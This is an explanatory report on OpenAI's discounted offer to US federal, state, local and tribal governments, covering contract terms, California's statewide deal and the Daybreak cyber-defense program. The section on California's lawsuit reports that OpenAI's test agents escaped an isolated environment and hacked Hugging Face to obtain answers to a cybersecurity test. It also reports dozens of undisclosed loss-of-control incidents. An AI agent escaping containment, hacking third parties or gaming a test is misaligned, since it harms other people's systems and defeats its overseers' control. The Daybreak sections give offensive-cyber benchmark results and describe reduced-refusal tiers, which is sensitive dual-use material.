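The purchasing route affects who owes these duties. If OpenAI sells directly to the agency, it is the prime contractor and answers directly to the government. If the agency buys from a reseller, the reseller is the prime contractor and must pass the relevant duties down to OpenAI, which develops and runs the model. The reseller remains responsible for implementing the clause, even though it cannot inspect or change the model. When something goes wrong, the agency may have to seek a remedy from the reseller, which then has to seek one from OpenAI.

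### Industry's objections and GSA's changes

The March 2026 draft drew strong criticism from companies, which objected to its broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited license it gave the government (Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). That license would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. GSA withdrew the license in June and added protections for trade secrets and for material contractors already owned (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The agency also gave contractors a chance to fix a problem before losing the contract.

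The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents government contractors, welcomed several of these revisions but wanted a clearer scope and a phased timetable. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no authority to make a governmentwide rule, and that a platform provider should not be responsible for models it doesn't control, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia argued that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data, yet the draft would have given it duties it could not fulfill.

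The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, made the argument most relevant to ChatGPT. It said a contractor that only supplies another company's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality or stop the maker's staff from reviewing content. This describes a ChatGPT reseller well. But if neither the reseller nor OpenAI had to accept these duties, the agency could hold no one responsible for them. The objection is a good reason to place the duties on the company able to carry them out, rather than to drop them.

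GSA moved some way in that direction. The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it requires the prime contractor to make "best efforts" to vet them. GSA also relaxed the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but not for models with only public weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). OpenAI had joined more than 230 companies in a July letter defending such open-weight models, but the issue hardly affects an order for ChatGPT, whose models are closed.

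Civil liberties groups were concerned about the June draft's requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles", which were based on a 2025 executive order against what the White House called "woke AI". GSA removed most of this language, and Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah". But contractors must still provide related documentation on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that no one can be sure what that phrase means. Anex-Ries thought the remaining wording left officials some opportunity to put political pressure on suppliers, but less than the drafts had.

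McSherry's criticism seems fair. A supplier can measure how often its model gets a date wrong, but it has no agreed way to measure whether an answer is ideological. The government can suspend a model at any time, so a vague standard could also disrupt the agencies that rely on that model.

GSA said it was trying to reduce duplicated work and make the terms more commercially practical. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged "many improvements" but still expected parts of the clause to discourage companies from selling to the government. OpenAI signed an agreement that incorporates GSA's terms, which is some evidence that they are workable for a large AI company. It is weaker evidence that they are workable for small resellers, because those companies have fewer lawyers and less influence over the model's maker.

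### Whether the clause applies to an order

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing regulation for a category of contracts before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It will remain GSA policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking, which will include another public comment period. GSA has not announced dates for the rulemaking.

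A memo by Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, gives GSA's general instructions for such changes. Contracting officers must use the new wording in new contracts from its effective date and may use it earlier. They decide whether to add it to existing contracts. This matters for ChatGPT because an agency may place a new order under a reseller's Schedule contract that is years old.

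Wiley reported that GSA planned to add the clause to existing Schedule contracts through a catalog-wide update called MAS Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6. The inspectors' order would be best protected if the agency placed it after the reseller accepted that update. An agency that ordered in the first weeks of October may have a different version of the terms, or may be relying on OpenAI's standard terms, and could ask its contracting officer to add the final clause.

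### What the White House requires of agencies

The contract terms bind the supplier, while the agency must follow two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. GSA still cited both on its buying page in late November 2026.

M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, requires agencies to include contract terms that permanently bar suppliers from using nonpublic agency data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. A safety agency that bought ChatGPT without GSA's clause would still need such a term, and OpenAI's promise about its default practice would not fully replace it. The memorandum also directs agencies to guard against lock-in, for example by securing the right to take their data elsewhere, and to buy American AI where they can.

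M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, whether they bought it or built it. Larger agencies must have a chief AI officer, an internal board to oversee AI and a published strategy. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with some exceptions such as national security systems.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using it, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and let people appeal decisions that affect them. The agency must stop any use that does not meet these requirements unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

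Whether ChatGPT counts as high-impact depends on how an agency uses it. Using it to summarize a case file for an inspector who then reads the important pages is probably not high-impact, but using it to rank factories by danger and inspecting only those at the top of the list probably is. An agency could move from the first kind of use to the second without placing a new order, especially if inspectors come to trust the summaries and stop opening the files. The purchasing office might not notice, so the program's managers need to watch for this change.

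### Usage reports and the one-year review

Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, with a progress checkpoint after one year. If that year runs from the agreement's start, the checkpoint falls around October 2027, 15 months before the agreement ends.

Usage data from many agencies could help GSA in ways that no single agency's records could. It might show that agencies were using an expensive model for simple work, or that most accounts were idle. GSA could also use the data to negotiate the price after 2028. But GSA would be wise to ask agencies for their own records too, because OpenAI has an interest in both the renewal and the size of the reported savings. Savings against the commercial list price will look large even if an agency would never have paid that price.

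GSA has not publicly explained what the checkpoint can change. It might lead to better terms or only to a report. An agency that wants its problems considered could record from the start how often summaries contain errors, how long inspectors spend checking them, and what each finished case costs.

### Training for ordinary staff

Neither GSA nor OpenAI has announced an extra charge for the training in the agreement. Four days after the agreement was announced, OpenAI held a webinar for government buyers, OpenAI Academy's *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026), on how the new pricing works and how to get started. The main resource for employees is OpenAI's Academy, which, according to Bot Mutiny, offers training, deployment guidance, reusable materials, webinars and office hours.

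Under the previous $1 deal, agencies could also buy more intensive help from Carahsoft, in packages with introductory courses, training for an agency's own trainers, and five weeks to a year of support from consulting partners. OpenAI and GSA have not said whether the new agreement includes such help. An agency with 50,000 employees should ask, since office hours open to every government in the country may not give it enough help.

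OpenAI's courses can teach inspectors how to write a clear request or choose a cheaper model. The agency has to teach its own rules, such as whether inspectors may upload a file that names a whistleblower. It also has to teach them to check summaries against the original documents, preferably with examples of mistakes from its own pilot.

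## How state, local and tribal governments get the offer

A city can get OpenAI's federal price only if federal law lets it use GSA's contracts and its own purchasing rules let it accept a price that another government negotiated.

### Cooperative purchasing

In 2002, Congress allowed GSA to let state and local governments order from its technology contracts, under section 502(c) of title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Services for other entities*. GSA calls this cooperative purchasing. The law counts tribal governments, public school districts and public universities as "state or local" governments. It covers only technology and security equipment, including software such as ChatGPT.

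Governments used the program long before OneGov. Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission used it after finding nothing suitable in the state's own contracts, according to GSA (2024).

GSA's regulation, *Use of Federal Supply Schedule Contracts by Eligible Non-Federal Entities*, encourages sellers to accept orders from state, local and tribal governments but does not require them to. A seller has five days to decline an order, or 24 hours if the customer pays by credit card, according to GSA's *Help for state, local, and tribal governments to make MAS buys*. OpenAI is unlikely to decline these orders because it advertised the offer to all of these governments, but a reseller might not want a town's order worth $100 a month.

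In its terms for these orders, GSA reminds buyers to include the seller's Schedule contract number to confirm that they intend to buy through GSA. Most of that contract's terms then apply to a city's order, and the city can add terms that don't conflict with them. A city that orders directly from OpenAI without using a Schedule contract may get the same price, but it should not assume that it also gets GSA's terms. Even with a Schedule order, the city should ask whether GSA's AI clause protects city data, because GSA wrote it for federal purchases.

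### Territories and tribes

GSA's buying page lists territorial governments among those eligible for the ChatGPT discount, but neither announcement on September 10 mentioned them. The omission was probably an oversight, because GSA's help page and regulation both include territories among the governments that can use its contracts. Guam or Puerto Rico could reasonably expect the discount, but it would be wise to get written confirmation from the seller.

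A tribe's eligibility can depend on its location. The law's definition covers the governing bodies of federally recognized tribes in the continental United States outside Alaska. In Alaska, it covers the Native regional and village corporations, which are separate from tribal councils. An Alaska council may therefore need to use a different law, such as the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act, under which tribes run federal programs like health clinics themselves. A tribe with an active agreement under that act can buy from GSA's contracts, but only for the purposes of that agreement. A council could buy ChatGPT for its clinic's staff this way, but perhaps not for its tax office. GSA can determine whether a body is eligible.

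### Why local purchasing rules still apply

Cooperative purchasing lets a city use a federal contract, but the city must still follow its own law. GSA tells these buyers to comply with their state or local regulations and competitive procedures. If a city's code requires three quotes, its purchasing officer still needs them unless the code allows the city to rely on another government's contract.

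A county that pays for ChatGPT with a federal grant must also follow the granting agency's procedures. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, warns its grant recipients that using a GSA contract does not by itself satisfy the federal requirements for spending grant money.

### California's statewide agreement

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with California that covers state and local government employees. The terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* match the federal ones, with no monthly fee per user and 50% off usage. The agreement requires no minimum number of users or spending commitment, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026).

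Agencies order through a state program called Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS). California's technology department launched these contracts on June 29, 2026, for what it called "low-risk general office productivity solutions", in the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). The department's instructions to buyers, *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, and OpenAI's announcement together give the following steps:

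1. The agency reads OpenAI's contract and user instructions on one of the state's purchasing websites.
2. It assesses the risk of what it plans to do with the product.
3. It requests a quote.
4. It fills in Form 20A, the state's order form for technology and telecommunications. State bodies submit the form through the department's online system, and local governments email it to the department's contract administrator.

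OpenAI scheduled a webinar on the process for December 10.

The work required in the second step depends on the buyer. A department under the governor's direct authority must complete a written risk assessment. If the risk is low, it keeps the assessment on file and goes ahead with the order. If the risk is moderate or high, it must send the assessment to the technology department and wait for recommendations, and high-risk uses also require a consultation. The technology department only encourages cities, counties and other state bodies to assess the risk themselves. This respects local independence, but a small city with no AI specialist gets less outside checking than a large state department with several.

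Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* that California's agreement covers both ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, and that the technology department finalized it on December 1. Including the API would make the California offer clearer than the federal one, which leaves the API's status uncertain. But OpenAI's summary mentions the discount only for ChatGPT Enterprise, so a county planning to use the API should check that its quote shows half-price rates.

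The county should also check that its project suits a contract for low-risk office productivity. Drafting letters and summarizing reports are ordinary office work, but software that uses the API to sort benefit applications is hard to call low-risk because it could affect who gets paid and when.

### A separate contract at the federal price

The California agreement is very probably a separate state contract, not a way of ordering under GSA's agreement. Buyers use a state form and a state contract, and the California Department of Technology administers the process. The department's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN) Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI* (2025) sought such contracts with AI suppliers, with proposals due by January 20, 2026, nearly eight months before GSA announced its new terms with OpenAI.

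OpenAI said the partnership "builds on" OneGov 2.0, its name for the September offer. This is consistent with OpenAI using the same price in a new contract. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI signed a statewide agreement on the same terms it offers governments elsewhere.

| | GSA agreement | California agreement |
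|---|---|---|
| Negotiated by | GSA | California Department of Technology |
| License fee | $0 | $0 |
| Usage | 50% off | 50% off |
| Minimum purchase | None | None |
| Eligible | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments | California state and local governments |
| Ordering | Directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces | Quote and Form 20A |
| Discount ends | December 31, 2028 | Not announced |

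A California city that orders through the state contract may not keep its discount through 2028, and GSA's AI terms and the most-favored pricing reported by Bot Mutiny may not apply to its order. The state contract might offer better or worse protections. The city could presumably still use GSA's contracts, since California's agreement doesn't remove its eligibility under federal law, so it may be worth comparing the two before ordering.

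California Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced a similar arrangement for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on June 29, the day SITeS opened. State departments, cities and counties could buy Claude at a 50% discount, with free training and technical help from Anthropic, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) pointed out that the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk at the time.

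GSA later obtained a 40% discount on Claude. The two discounts may not apply to the same charges, but the comparison suggests that a large state can sometimes negotiate a price at least as good as the federal one, though few cities have that bargaining power.

California state departments also have an alternative to buying either product. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) describes a state-built assistant that gives employees access to several companies' models through one platform. More than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments used it during a pilot, and the state made it available to all departments on July 1.

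### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, eighteen days before the company announced the agreement. He filed the civil complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, and OpenAI Group PBC, its commercial arm. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so one part of the state government can sue a company while another buys from it.

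The case centers on a July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what was meant to be an isolated environment. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the complaint, about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

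Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reported a further allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

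Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

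OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI had earlier said that the incident did not affect customer data. It presumably meant its own customers' data, because Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five of its customers' datasets.

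None of these allegations concerns how OpenAI handles government data in ChatGPT Enterprise, so a city could reasonably buy the product while the case continues. But customers can't inspect OpenAI's systems and depend heavily on what the company tells them about safety, and Bonta calls those statements deceptive. The dispute over undisclosed incidents is a good reason for a city's contract to require OpenAI to report security incidents by a set deadline.

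### Other states, cities and tribes

California appears to be the only state that had announced an agreement on the new terms by early December 2026, and no tribe or territory appears to have announced an order. More governments may have signed up than have announced it, since a town that orders ChatGPT for 20 employees has little reason to issue a press release. The offer had also been open for only two months.

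Several state and local governments bought or tested ChatGPT before the new offer. Pennsylvania was the first state to try ChatGPT Enterprise, in a pilot covered in ITPro's *Pennsylvania's OpenAI deal shows US authorities are flocking to generative AI*. The Oregon Health Authority sought 150 ChatGPT Enterprise licenses after its technology office vetted and approved it. OpenAI also cites work by agencies in Minnesota, North Carolina and Georgia.

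Orange County, Florida, has bought ChatGPT Enterprise twice. In June 2025 it paid $174,000 for 500 annual subscriptions, or $348 each, according to Govly's purchase record *Orange County M00000118487*. It used a contract from NASPO, the association of state purchasing officials, so counties can also get negotiated prices without going through GSA. Five months later it ordered 1,000 subscriptions for $181,313, or about $181 each, according to Govly.

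That second order runs until January 13, 2027, so the county will soon have to decide whether to change to the new terms. It now pays about $15 per user a month, so switching would save money if the average employee uses less than about $30 worth a month at list price. Otherwise a fixed price would be cheaper, if the county can still get one.

Universities face the same choice. The Los Angeles news site LAist reported that California State University renewed a separate contract for OpenAI's college product at $13 million a year, covering up to 675,000 users. That is about $19 per user a year, which would buy only about $39 worth of usage at list price under the new half-price offer. The law allows public universities to use GSA's contracts, but one with many active students might pay far more by the token.

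In January 2026, the technology officer of San Francisco's school district signed an order for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, to cover 12,000 users. OpenAI countersigned four days later. The district then took the contract off the agenda for its February 10 board meeting, in the middle of labor talks, according to Briefly's *In midst of labor talks, SFUSD proposes deal with OpenAI* (2026). The document given to the board had the price blacked out. This happened months before the new offer, so it doesn't show how the district would respond to it, but it illustrates that a local purchase can depend on elected board members and employees' unions as well as on cost.

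### What limits small governments

The lack of a minimum purchase helps small governments most. Faisal noted that a rural county office can start with a single project. But buying and managing ChatGPT for fewer users doesn't take proportionally less work.

Suppose a town has 40 employees, each using $5 of ChatGPT a month at list price. At commercial rates, the town would pay $800 a month, including $600 in license fees. Under the offer, it would pay $100 a month, or $2,700 over 27 months. If its outside lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends ten hours on the contract, the legal review would cost $3,000, more than the town would pay for ChatGPT over the whole period.

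Some governments can't legally agree to terms that are common in software contracts, such as a promise to cover the supplier's legal costs. Police records may also come under separate security rules. A statewide contract leaves less work for a town's lawyer because the state's lawyers have already negotiated the main terms, but each town still has to check its own rules.

Depending on the state, public records laws may also cover an employee's questions to ChatGPT and its answers, which the town must then keep for a set period and release on request. Before staff start using ChatGPT, the town needs to know how long ChatGPT stores conversations, who can delete them and how to export them. It also needs someone to remove private information before releasing a record, such as a resident's letter about a medical problem that a clerk pasted into a conversation. In a small town, the person who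 handles records requests may also run the computers and pay the invoices.

Usage-based bills are harder to predict with so few users. In a department of thousands, one employee who starts running agents all day barely changes the total. In the 40-person town, one employee whose usage rises to $500 a month at list price would raise the bill from $100 to about $348. OpenAI's spending controls can prevent this if someone at the town sets them before the first bill arrives.

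## Cyber defense support

Governments can apply to use OpenAI's models to find and fix weaknesses in their own computer systems, with fewer refusals than ordinary customers get. OpenAI provides this access through Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing.

### Why models refuse security requests

Attackers and defenders ask AI models many of the same questions. A programmer at a county tax office may want a model to find a flaw in the county's website and confirm it is real. A thief would want the same thing, and the wording of the request may not show which of them sent it.

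OpenAI restricts these requests in two ways. Its systems screen requests and can block, slow or reroute them before the model answers, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. The models also decline some requests because of their training. Both restrictions can affect honest users. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

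Daybreak Blue relaxes the screening but leaves the model's training unchanged. Daybreak Red adds specialized models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced security work, most of it close to what an attacker would do. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model.

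The test left out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless. Because OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work when it introduced the tiers, a city can't tell from these results how many refusals its staff would avoid by using Blue.

### What each tier allows

The table shows the terms for governments in late November 2026, based on OpenAI's guide to Daybreak and its September announcement. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses.

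| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Ranking reported flaws, analyzing malicious software, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Penetration testing, proving that a flaw is exploitable, advanced research |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Blue's models, newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialized cyber models |
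| Approval | Not needed | Promised to every verified government body | On request, with stricter checks |
| Price | 50% off usage | 50% off | Standard commercial price |

Blue's main limitation is its list of models. GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so a city's security team has to choose between OpenAI's most capable models and fewer refusals. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers but has not given a date.

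Red approval doesn't unlock everything either. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and extra security measures.

Red also costs much more. Maxim AI's *Compare daybreak-red-latest with other models*, a software vendor's price listing, put Red at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in August. At those rates, a review that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $40, compared with $15 for the same number of tokens with GPT-6 Astra at the government discount. Most governments will probably need Red only occasionally, and some may do better to hire a specialist firm that already has it.

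### Verification and monitoring

OpenAI promises to approve "every verified government entity" for Blue, whereas under its general guide to Daybreak, approval is not automatic and a purchase alone does not guarantee access. These statements can both be true if verification is the only requirement for governments, but a town should still apply well before it needs the models.

OpenAI may ask an organization about its security staff, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. The guide does not specify what proof a government body needs. A federal department will presumably qualify easily, while a rural water district with two employees and no official email domain may find it harder.

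Public employees should apply through their employer. Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They must also turn on an account setting that OpenAI does not offer on enterprise-managed accounts. Individuals cannot apply for Red.

Approval has no effect until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects. In Codex, the user then has to switch it on before making a request. A team that misses either step will get the same refusals as before.

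Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share their access with outsiders. A state security office could therefore probably examine a town's network with the town's permission, but it could not share its access with the town's staff.

OpenAI monitors how customers use Daybreak and requires them to attest that their work is authorized. It may keep customers' requests unless they separately arrange "zero data retention". OpenAI could therefore hold a record of a government's unrepaired security weaknesses for some time. An agency should find out how long OpenAI would keep that record and who could read it.

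OpenAI also advises customers to run security agents in environments isolated from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems an agent may access. It recommends an automatic review that can block risky actions. These precautions protect the customer from the agent as well as from outsiders, since an agent allowed to test a system may also be able to damage it.

### From code review to a tested fix

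Suppose a county wants to look for security flaws in the website where residents pay their water bills. A contractor wrote the site ten years ago, and nobody at the county knows the code well. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program's main web page, describes this kind of work as a loop in which a team lists its systems, looks for flaws, confirms them, finds someone responsible for fixing each one, and then makes and checks the repairs.

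The county gives the model a copy of the code and asks for a security review, which standard access allows. The model reports that one page might show a resident someone else's bill, because the code doesn't seem to check who is signed in.

That is only a suspicion, since another part of the site might make the check. The county has the model test the page on a separate copy of the site that contains only invented residents. If one invented resident can see another's bill, the flaw is real. Ordinary safeguards might interrupt this test, and Blue should make that less likely. To find out how much damage an attacker could do by combining this flaw with others, the county would probably need Red.

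A county programmer then takes charge of fixing the flaw. The model drafts a small change that adds the missing check, along with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The programmer reads the change, makes sure residents can still pay their bills, and puts it on the live site. Someone then confirms that the flaw is gone there. The county keeps the test so it will notice if a later edit brings the flaw back.

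OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a Defense Factory, a continuous version of this process that OpenAI is building for its own systems. A county could get much of the benefit by repeating the review whenever it changes the site.

### The attacks on water systems

In July 2026, hackers attacked drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the suspected attackers had links to Iran and locked many operators out of their own systems, and several places temporarily lost water. By August 1, Michigan had joined Minnesota in reporting attacks and the FBI was investigating, according to *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting hackers* (Casey, 2026).

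The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 targeted systems that month. Most of the attacks came through programmable logic controllers (small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves) that utilities had connected directly to cellular modems. CISA found no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The reported shutoffs are consistent with that finding only if they were short or affected few people.

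OpenAI responded by offering affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It is unclear whether the $1 million was a total or a limit for each recipient. SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* describes an offer of $1 million to Michigan alone. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), teams used the help to review code and settings, confirm flaws and test repairs while the water kept running. OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

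### The $1 billion program

The $1 billion that OpenAI committed on September 3 is for defenders with small budgets, and the company wants them to use it within about six months, by early March 2027. The first priorities include water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, and people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI started with the United States and planned to add partner countries. Later that month it opened Daybreak to Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure, Stan (2026) reports in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*.

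Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility cannot use it to hire an engineer or replace an old controller. If OpenAI values the credits at list price, as companies often do, the program costs it less than $1 billion.

The program includes a six-month pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports the cyber defense of state, local, tribal and territorial bodies. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs MS-ISAC. Participants will use OpenAI's models to find, confirm, rank and help repair weaknesses. They will also receive guided training and hands-on assistance.

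The Center for Internet Security (2026) plans to include organizations of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience in the pilot, then publish guidance and lessons for others. The published guidance could be more valuable than the direct help to participants, since MS-ISAC serves thousands of organizations. Neither partner announced how many would take part. The lessons will be most useful if the center also reports how many staff hours the repairs took and which participants gave up.

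### Credits and the government discount

The $1 billion program and the half-price offer both make Daybreak cheaper, but they have different rules.

| | Subsidized access | Government discount |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Selected defenders, including private utilities, banks and nonprofits | Every verified government body |
| Benefit | Credits, training and support, in amounts that may vary | 50% off Blue, with training |
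| Certainty | An application guarantees neither funding nor access | OpenAI promises approval once it has verified the body |
| Intended period | About six months from September 2026 | No separate end date announced |

A privately owned water company is not a government, so it would have to apply for credits. A city-owned utility could qualify for both the credits and the half-price rate. OpenAI has not said publicly whether a city can spend credits at the half-price rate, which would double the usage they cover. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not promise applicants a timeline. A city with an urgent problem would do better to start with the discount and apply for credits at the same time.

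### OpenAI's argument for urgency

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the case for this support in an August essay, *The Defender's Window*. Models can increasingly automate parts of real attacks, and OpenAI has been releasing its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted defenders. But other companies publish open-weight models, which attackers can run without the maker's supervision. Brockman estimates that these models' cyber skills are only a few months behind those of the best models. Defenders therefore have a few months to find old flaws in their systems before attackers can search for them with similar tools.

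Brockman expects AI to favor defenders in the long run if they act quickly. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and models good at mathematics could help prove that a program has certain security properties. Brockman had ChatGPT check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, although he thought many were probably not exploitable on their own. A county's old billing system would take much longer, because a mistaken repair could stop people from paying.

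In the essay, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brockman also admits that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that, the same month, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed this risk. OpenAI's mistake is decent evidence that the danger is real, but it also gives customers a reason to want outside checks on what the company tells them.

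On August 27, OpenAI and other organizations made a similar argument in an open letter, which eventually had 156 signatories. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to fund defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and to speed up programs that give trusted defenders access to capable models. It asks AI companies to provide funding, training and hands-on help. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also signed, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

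All four companies sell AI or the computing power to run it, so they would gain from the spending they recommend. That is a reason to check their argument against other evidence, but not to dismiss it.

### Are attackers already using AI?

On August 19, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies called this an active threat and named water systems among the sectors at risk, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). They judged that AI had greatly reduced the skill and time such attacks require, CyberScoop reported. This strongly supports Brockman's first premise because the agencies investigate attacks and don't sell AI models.

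The July attacks on water systems are weaker evidence because an attacker doesn't need an advanced model to find a controller connected to the internet. The best fix may be to disconnect the controller. AI could help a utility list its exposed equipment, but a technician might still have to drive to each pumping station.

### How skilled are the models?

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its FrontierCyber test sets goals on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

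Irregular also tested whether the models could carry out a multi-stage attack and recover from failures. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for Sol. The models were almost equal on tasks about avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, those with strong protections throughout.

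A small utility is unlikely to have fully hardened systems, so that limit should not reassure it much. The results also show what defenders lose because of Blue's restrictions. Blue unlocks GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol, the newer model available through Blue, may fall between them, but Irregular did not include it in this comparison.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a different skill with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI later reported a score of 7 out of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulation. These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra. The simulated network is small and has no staff trying to stop the attack, so the scores are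 better evidence of a model's persistence than of its chances against a well-run security team.

AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in a copy of the institute's own research platform. One model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a five-step route to other people's data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alarm system detected none of the activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. The institute repaired the faults. The test is probably the best independent evidence that models can uncover serious, unknown flaws in a professionally run system on a modest budget.

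How long defenders have to prepare depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that leading models made in 2026. Brockman's estimate of a few months is therefore plausible but uncertain.

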